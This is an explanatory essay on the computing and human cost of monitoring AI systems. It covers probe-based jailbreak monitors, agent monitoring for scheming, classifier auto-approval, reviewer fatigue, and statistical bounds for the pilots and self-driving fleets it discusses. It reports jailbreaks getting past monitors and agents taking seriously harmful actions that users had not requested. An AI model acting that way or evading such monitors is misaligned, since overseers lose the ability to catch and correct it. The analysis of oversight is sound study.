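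The hardest part of the work was getting probes trained on short inputs to handle long ones. A harmful passage in a long document may affect only a few of many thousands of tokens, so a probe that averages over the whole document could miss it, while one that responds to any single token would raise constant false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues addressed a similar problem by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time in training, so that a single high score doesn't trigger a refusal.

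Google's task was also harder. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, a review comparing the two projects, notes that Google was trying to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried.

### Does a monitor with more computing catch more?

Extra computing improves monitoring in some cases but makes little difference in others. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that none could stop more attacks just by refusing more. A probe let fewer attacks through than a small classifier and almost matched a classifier three times as large, though both classifiers needed thousands of times as much computing as the probe. However, the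 probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks got through. Using fewer layers consistently made it worse, and since even the full probe costs next to nothing to run, there is little reason to leave any out.

Combining monitors worked best when they made different mistakes. The probe and the larger classifier together missed fewer attacks than the two classifiers together, even though the second pair used more computing. The two classifiers' verdicts were more closely correlated, so the second one added less, as with the panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but a plain average of the probe and classifier did almost as well.

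*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that can use more computation on difficult inputs. It starts with a weighted sum of activations. If the result is still uncertain, it adds more complicated terms, which multiply activations together. This was often about as accurate as using every term on every input, and took little more computation than the weighted sum alone. But the extra terms had little accuracy to add. On a scale of 100, a probe that used products of pairs of activations always scored within two points of one that used only the weighted sum.

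Reading the whole exchange seems to have been a better use of computing. It used 50% more computing than the older design, and testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. The counts are small, though. If the final system had been as easy to break as the older design, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the final system uses much less computing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

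### Monitoring coding agents

Agents are in some ways easier to monitor than people. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but would be impractical and socially unacceptable for human staff. However, monitoring an agent can take much more computing than checking a chat, because an agent may run hundreds of commands that look harmless individually, and the monitor has to follow the whole run to judge their combined effect.

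In 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, reviewed almost every run, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and people reviewed the more serious cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

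OpenAI's monitoring produced about seven moderate alerts a day, or at most one for every 10,000 runs. If each took an hour to investigate, the work would fill slightly more than one full-time job. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even ten million runs would have produced 10,000 false alarms, which would have taken 10,000 hours to investigate. Using a strong model to read everything probably saved OpenAI a great deal of human time.

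A small number of alerts could also mean that the monitor missed incidents. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, so this is an easy test, and it doesn't show how many incidents both the monitor and the employees missed.

OpenAI has since divided monitoring into layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond at the end. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. These checks are part of the cost of monitoring, but an overhead figure that counts only the monitors' computing leaves them out.

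OpenAI now monitors customers' agents as well. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks all use of its Astra model that involves tools and describes the computing cost as significant. A probe may make ordinary chat almost free to monitor, but agents still seem to need more expensive checks.

The cost also depends on when the monitor checks the agent's work. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the record once at the end processes 40,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after each step processes 820,000, about 20 times as many. Developers can avoid most of this repeated processing by caching, or storing the results for text the monitor has already read. Cunningham and colleagues use caching to check answers while the model is still writing them.

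A check that runs after a harmful command can't stop it, so its value depends on whether someone can still undo the damage. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen, as the auto mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code already does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes both approaches for the company's internal agents. Some monitoring runs after an action, while code reviews, restricted environments and blocking classifiers can prevent one. Blocking checks also slow the agent down, and a two-second check before each of 40 steps would add 80 seconds.

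### How much computing goes to safety

Anthropic has started to publish figures on its own development work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research AI systems do, how well Anthropic can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, and how it allocates its computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents increasingly hand over dozens of tasks to other agents. One request from a person can therefore produce many runs to monitor.

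EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development, while research driven by AI used about 12%.

The 6% is safety work's share of research computing, so it doesn't measure monitoring overhead. Research computing is separate from the computing that answers customers, and safety work can include much besides monitoring. The figure also covers only one week, which is too short to show a trend.

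One reason Anthropic gives for measuring computing is that outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. The company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these figures. It also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down development.

### The people behind a cheap monitor

A monitor that costs almost nothing to run can still create a lot of human work. If a service handles one billion messages a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, there will be about a million false alarms a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, a full day's work for some 2,100 people. By comparison, Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours in total trying to break the company's newest classifier system.

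At $31 an hour, Mercor's average rate for people who train AI models, the reviews would cost about $517,000 a day. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about $258,000 a day, or 0.026 cents per message. A monitor that achieved this would pay for itself if its extra computing cost less than 0.026 cents per message.

Most of the reviewers' time would go on harmless messages. If 10,000 of the billion messages were really harmful and the monitor caught 90% of them, the flags would include 9,000 real cases and a million false ones:

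**share of flags that are real = real cases caught ÷ (real cases caught + false alarms)**

Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, and reviewers would spend almost two hours on average finding each real case. If harmful messages became ten times rarer, each real case would take about 19 hours to find, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. Similarly, examples of catastrophes took longer to collect as the Pong agent improved.

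Adding another automated check before human review can reduce the work. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. People then have about 18,100 flags to review, which takes around 300 hours at a minute each, and nearly half of the flags are real. But the remaining flags are probably harder to judge, and at ten minutes each they would take about 3,000 hours. The extra check would also discard 900 real cases that the monitor had caught.

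A developer can also let the software decide, as Anthropic does with classifiers that refuse requests. This removes the review work, but users are then affected by the software's mistakes. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a billion messages a day would refuse 500,000 of them. If most were harmless, hundreds of thousands of people would have to rephrase their question or go without an answer.

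If traffic rose tenfold, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.01% to keep the number of human reviewers at 2,100.

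## What happens to human attention as agents improve

Escalating a case to a person helps only if the person examines it properly. People who supervise an AI agent all day have to decide how closely to watch it, and their habits change as they get used to the agent. The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default.

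### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of the tool. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

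The trend seems to be the opposite among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

| Measure | Unit | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | Share of sessions | New and experienced users | About 20% to over 40% |
| Interruptions | Share of turns | New and experienced users | 5% to about 9% |
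| Interventions | Number per session | Anthropic's staff, over four months | 5.4 to 3.3 |

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. A user who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, since they can refuse the next command, but once they turn approvals off, they can step in only by interrupting. Interruptions can also become more common per turn while becoming rarer per session. For example, a user who gives the agent 100 small jobs in one session and interrupts 5% of them makes five interruptions. If they give it 30 larger jobs in a later session and interrupt 9%, they make about 2.7.

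None of the figures gives the total amount of human work, which also depends on how many sessions people ran.

Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching a fault. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The rise in auto-approval may have another explanation too, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

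Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is probably partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly makes up for the lower involvement by asking more questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This saves people from watching for every problem, but it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

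Anthropic acknowledges that software is also easier to supervise in this way than most work, because people can test and compare the results before they release them. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract without interruption may have to read the whole contract afterwards.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure what people miss. To measure that, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers did coding work in a specially built environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

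Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier performed equally well throughout a session.

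Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of those commands if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

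The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, which probably made them less careful. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though they didn't know what for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without stopping. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

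Even so, real users don't seem to be much more attentive. They approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

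Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

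### The price of each catch

Inattention makes manual approval more expensive than the few seconds per prompt suggest. The number of prompts that people have to answer for each dangerous command they catch is:

**prompts per catch = 1 ÷ (share of commands that are dangerous × share of dangerous commands caught)**

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Prompts per catch | Human time per catch |
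|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 17% (early in a session) | 5,900 | 8 hours |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7,400 | 10 hours |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 20,000 | 28 hours |

In this example, each catch costs 20 times as much with a tired reviewer as with a perfect one. As with the Pong agent, each catch would take ten times as long if dangerous commands became ten times rarer.

The classifier's advantage could also shrink as agents run more commands. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116, so auto mode users would have to run nearly eight times as many commands for the same number of dangerous ones to get through. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete only about 25% more code changes, although each change may now involve more commands.

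### More output than anyone can read

Reviewing finished work instead of individual commands reduces interruptions, but agents can produce far more work than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) explains that this ratio leaves out agents that run on their own, and puts it at 19 to 1 in the research departments.

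Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's figures by department:

| Department | Time to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
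| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

The estimates assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At those rates, 424 hours of reading comes to about 8.5 million tokens per person per week. An engineer who set aside ten hours for reading would get through about 2.4% of it. Nobody needs to read all of it, because it probably includes drafts that the agent later replaced and code that tests can check. But reading is only part of reviewing, since someone can read a calculation at 250 words a minute without checking whether it is right.

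Agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This share would rise as agents got faster, even if people answered as quickly as before. If an agent works for 12 minutes of an hour-long session and waits for 48, a new version that does the same work in six minutes would raise the waiting share from 80% to 89%. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost the company very little.

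The growth of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to track agents and monitoring what they do, is a clearer sign that oversight is taking more human attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and Dominguez dates the rise to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Some employees have built agents that sort requests from other agents, or have one agent review another's work. The agents are poor at signalling what is urgent. One engineer compared them to a group of children in which one wants a juice box opened as badly as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Better sorting would therefore help.

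Meta-work includes giving instructions as well as oversight, so not all of the increase is oversight. The increase is also measured as a share of sessions, so if employees ran twice as many sessions in spring as in autumn, the number devoted to meta-work rose 4.4-fold. An organisation that counted only the time people spent reviewing finished work would miss this increase.

So far, the lack of time to read code hasn't visibly made it worse. Dominguez reports that engineers removed or reversed agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study, adds that the comparison covered the first 90 days after the code was written. This is reassuring about ordinary faults, but less informative about faults that take longer to appear or that nobody notices because nobody has read the code.

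### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, writing about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely controls the plant by hand has to do so when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills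 they learned before automation, but their successors may never acquire them.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. This part of the cost of oversight can therefore rise because a system has become more reliable.

There are signs of the same problem in software. An earlier Anthropic study of its own engineers reported that some worried about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code, though these worries don't measure actual loss of skill. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and Hochstein asks where senior engineers will come from if the industry stops hiring junior ones. Catalini and colleagues expect the same shortage of experienced reviewers across the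 economy.

### Paying people to stay alert

Paying reviewers to concentrate becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to a model by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. When errors are rare, reviewers must put effort into checking work that is almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them doing it rises sharply. A company may then reasonably delay adopting a better AI system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps reviewers engaged.

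A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose checking a case costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and the company can't tell whether the reviewer has really checked. It can see only whether a mistake gets through, and it withholds the fee if one does. A reviewer who approves everything without looking still collects the fee whenever the AI system was right. Checking is worth the effort only if:

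**fee × error rate ≥ cost of effort**

The smallest fee that works is therefore the cost of effort divided by the error rate. The company gains from paying it only if the harm from an average error exceeds the fee divided by the error rate.

| Error rate | Smallest fee per case | Harm per error that justifies review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 million |

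Each time the system's error rate falls tenfold, the reviewer's fee per case rises tenfold, and the harm an error must cause to justify the review rises a hundredfold. If the company could see whether reviewers were working, it could pay them $1 per case at any error rate, and the required harm would rise only tenfold.

Real companies have other options, such as paying reviewers a bonus for each error they find. A $1,000 bonus would cost only about $1 per case on average at the lowest error rate, but reviewers might wait through a thousand cases for one payment, and someone would have to confirm that the errors they reported were real. Many people also check carefully out of professional pride. Knowledge at Wharton warns that such norms aren't enough when AI rarely fails, but a theoretical model can't determine how much extra pay real reviewers would need, so that would have to be measured.

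### When more review means less safety

If attention runs out, sending more cases to a reviewer could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer who judges every case correctly up to some capacity and then gets worse with each further review:

**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

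Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and an automated guard decides which ones the reviewer sees. In the table, the reviewer can check 25 actions, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

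If the guard sends the reviewer only ten of the 100 actions, it leaves out half of the dangerous ones. If it sends all 100, the reviewer sees every dangerous action but gets tired and misses many of the later ones. Safety therefore rises at first and then falls as the guard escalates more actions.

Turan ran the simulation on actions by coding agents, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many hard cases. He labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or as too dangerous to allow.

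| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that the upside-down U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that he hasn't measured it in people. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, for example, and recovery during breaks could raise the best share to escalate. If reliability didn't fall at all, escalating everything would always be safest.

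Turan's simulated reviewer is also much better than Anthropic's testers. It still catches 20% of dangerous actions when most exhausted, while the testers caught only about 17% early in a session. But the best amount of review depends on how quickly attention declines as well as where it starts, and the testers' attention did decline. In a rough calculation based on their results, people catch 17% of dangerous commands in their first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50, so reviewing all 100 catches 11%. Reviewing only the 50 that an automated guard rates riskiest catches more, provided these include at least 65% of the dangerous commands, so the guard doesn't have to be very good for selective review to work better.

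The guard needs a definition of risk, and people may not agree on one. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a company would still have to decide whose judgment the guard should follow.

### Fewer prompts, chosen by stakes

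Auto mode is the best-tested way to reduce approval prompts. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports similar results from its own automated review. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These classifiers increase the computing needed for monitoring, but they save people from answering dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

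It's less certain that people look more carefully at the prompts that remain. The testers' decline over a session suggests they would, at least if the number of prompts caused the decline. But if people relax because they trust the classifier, they might give the remaining prompts even less thought.

Some decisions seem to get more attention than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans come up less often and set the direction for many later steps, so a few minutes of review can prevent a lot of wasted work. However, these percentages don't measure how well users detect danger. A user may reject a sensible plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan that looks safe can still lead to a dangerous command.

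Choosing which actions to review by their stakes could save people a lot of work because few actions are hard to undo. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people reviewed only those, they would see eight actions in every 1,000, though the number to review would still grow as agents do more work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

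Careful attention doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Analysts choosing between two options without regard to the agent's view would have agreed with it about half the time.

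Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a company that relies on experts for important decisions may be getting the agent's preference, approved by an expert. Experts could avoid this by writing down their own choice before they see the agent's, at least where a wrong choice would be expensive. They would then do more of the thinking themselves, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

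Knowledge at Wharton suggests making AI systems predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. A system that gets 2% of all cases wrong, but only on tax questions, might take less effort to oversee than one with a 1% error rate spread over everything. If tax questions made up a tenth of the cases, reviewers would examine only those and find an error in one of every five.

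### Planting errors on purpose

Employers can also plant known errors among the real cases to keep reviewers alert. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Planting errors in the work under review gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of similar real ones. If they also find eight real errors, they have probably missed about two more. Anthropic used this method to measure its testers' attention, and a company could use it to find out when its reviewers need a break.

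Planting errors could also lower the fee needed to keep reviewers vigilant. In the earlier example, a system with a 0.1% error rate required a fee of $1,000 per case. If the company plants errors in a further 2% of cases and withholds the fee when a reviewer misses one, a reviewer who skips a case has a 2.1% chance of losing the fee. The smallest fee that motivates checking then falls to about $48.

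To use this method, people have to create realistic errors and replace them before reviewers learn to recognise them. The company has to make sure that no planted error takes effect, and reviewers spend time on cases that aren't real. More importantly, planted errors only test whether reviewers catch faults that someone has already imagined. A reviewer who catches every planted password leak might still miss a subtle mistake in a payment calculation.

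Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but Anthropic planted only one in each session and told nobody what it was measuring. It is still unknown whether planting errors regularly would keep coding reviewers alert for months. Bainbridge's concern about skill would remain either way, because an alert reviewer can still lack the practice to take over when an agent fails.

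## Why rare failures take more testing to rule out

A physician who carefully checks 100 of a system's decisions and finds nothing wrong still can't rule out occasional failures. A system that fails on average once in every 40 cases would get through 100 cases without a failure about 8% of the time. Before an organisation cuts back on review, it needs to know what failure rate its record can rule out.

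### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the bound, one looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

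If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The table combines the rule with the two prices from earlier, 52 cents for a one-minute judgment and $156 for an expert review.

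| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at 52 cents each | Cost at $156 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $156 | $46,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,560 | $468,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $15,600 | $4.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $156,000 | $47 million |

Confirming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Improving the system doesn't shorten the test, because the number of trials depends only on the bound. A better system is more likely to pass, but it has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass, but supporting the same 1% bound then takes about 474 trials.

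### What has to be true of the trials

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Ten prescriptions for one patient, for example, provide less evidence than ten for different patients. The tester also has to count every trial. A developer who repeats a 300-case test until it shows no failures hasn't shown that the failure rate is below 1%.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 100 approvals without an objection would show only that fewer than about 22% of the commands were dangerous.

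The most important assumption is that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose one patient in 50 takes a drug that interacts badly with a new prescription, and the test includes none of these patients. The system could then pass any number of trials and still fail all of these patients in use, a failure rate of 2%.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is letting several companies' AI systems prescribe medicine, with physician review that loosens in stages. One of the companies, Nolla Health, offers adults topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.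 In the third, a physician reviews a sample every week.

If the physician finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. A 3% bound is a weak basis for letting prescriptions out before anyone has checked them, though the risk may be acceptable for a skin cream. At a 3% error rate, about 15 of the next 500 patients would receive a wrong prescription, and the physician would find out only afterwards.

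A test with no errors is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%.

Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, allows some disagreement between clinicians and the system. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians review the first 250 cases in advance and must agree with the system in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, with a threshold of 99%. A system that clinicians disagreed with 2% of the time in the long run would still have about a 44% chance of passing the first stage. Ten disagreements in the second stage would be compatible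 with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 1.7%.

The state's oldest pilot shows how hard it can be to reach such thresholds. Doctronic's system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Five months later, physicians were still reviewing every case and agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If clinicians disagree with each other in about 9% of cases, no system could reach 98% agreement on such cases, however good its decisions were. The state would need several clinicians to judge each disputed case, which would cost more.

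The error rate that testing can rule out also depends on whether the count covers all drugs together or each class separately. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 patients, in a program covering 192 drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes it as 250 renewals in each drug class. With 250 patients in total, a class that made up 2% of renewals would contribute about five cases, too few to rule out even a 40% error rate. With 250 renewals in each class, the bound is 1.2% for every class, but 20 classes would require 5,000 reviews.

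### What a weekly sample can still detect

Once a pilot moves to sampling, review mainly protects against sudden changes. In such a pilot, a physician might check a random 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions a system issues each week.

| Error rate | Wrong prescriptions per week | Chance that one week's sample contains an error | Chance over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 39% | 99.8% |
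| 0.1% | 1 | 4.9% | 45% |

If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the physician would probably see an error within a week, but a steady rate of 0.1% could easily go unnoticed for three months.

Because the physician checks one prescription in 20, an average of 20 patients will have received a wrong prescription by the time the first error turns up in a sample. This average is the same at any error rate, but a rarer error takes longer to reach 20 patients. The physician would have to check twice as many prescriptions to halve the number. Reports from outside the sample can also help. In Legion's pilot, pharmacists can send cases to a person, and the company must report complaints and adverse outcomes every month.

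### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an example of this problem, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. It found that this would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count. At the benchmark rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles.

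Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that the most any developer had driven by then was about 1.3 million miles. She said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's driverless taxi fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and was driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet covers 1.3 million miles in little more than two days, 275 million in about 16 months, and 8.8 billion in about 42 years. If Waymo's cars were exactly as safe as the benchmark, they would have about a 10% chance of going a whole year without a death.

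Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to measure how often they happen. Kusano and colleagues, a team mostly from Waymo, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. At the human rate, the same distance would produce only 0.6 deaths on average, so a record without deaths would be very weak evidence that the cars kill fewer people. Inferring this from the injury figures requires assuming that the two rates fall together. That is plausible, but a rare kind of software fault could cause few injuries overall and still be unusually deadly.

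Waymo's cars receive far less human attention per mile than a car with a backup driver. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. That comes to about 11,800 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles. A backup driver in a car averaging 20 miles an hour would spend one hour for every 20 miles, 17 times as much. The remote staff answer requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice, but they don't watch the cars continuously. The reduction therefore depends on the software detecting when a car needs help.

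It's less clear whether remote work per mile has fallen over time. A letter from the office of US Senator Markey, who is investigating these operations, contrasts two earlier figures. Waymo publicly reported 21 disengagements (when a person takes over from the driving system) over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, while a former remote operator reportedly said he had to step in about 30 times a day. These figures may count different things, and neither can be compared directly with the number of staff on duty in 2026. Waymo's staffing figure also leaves out engineers and testers, whose work is part of the cost of oversight.

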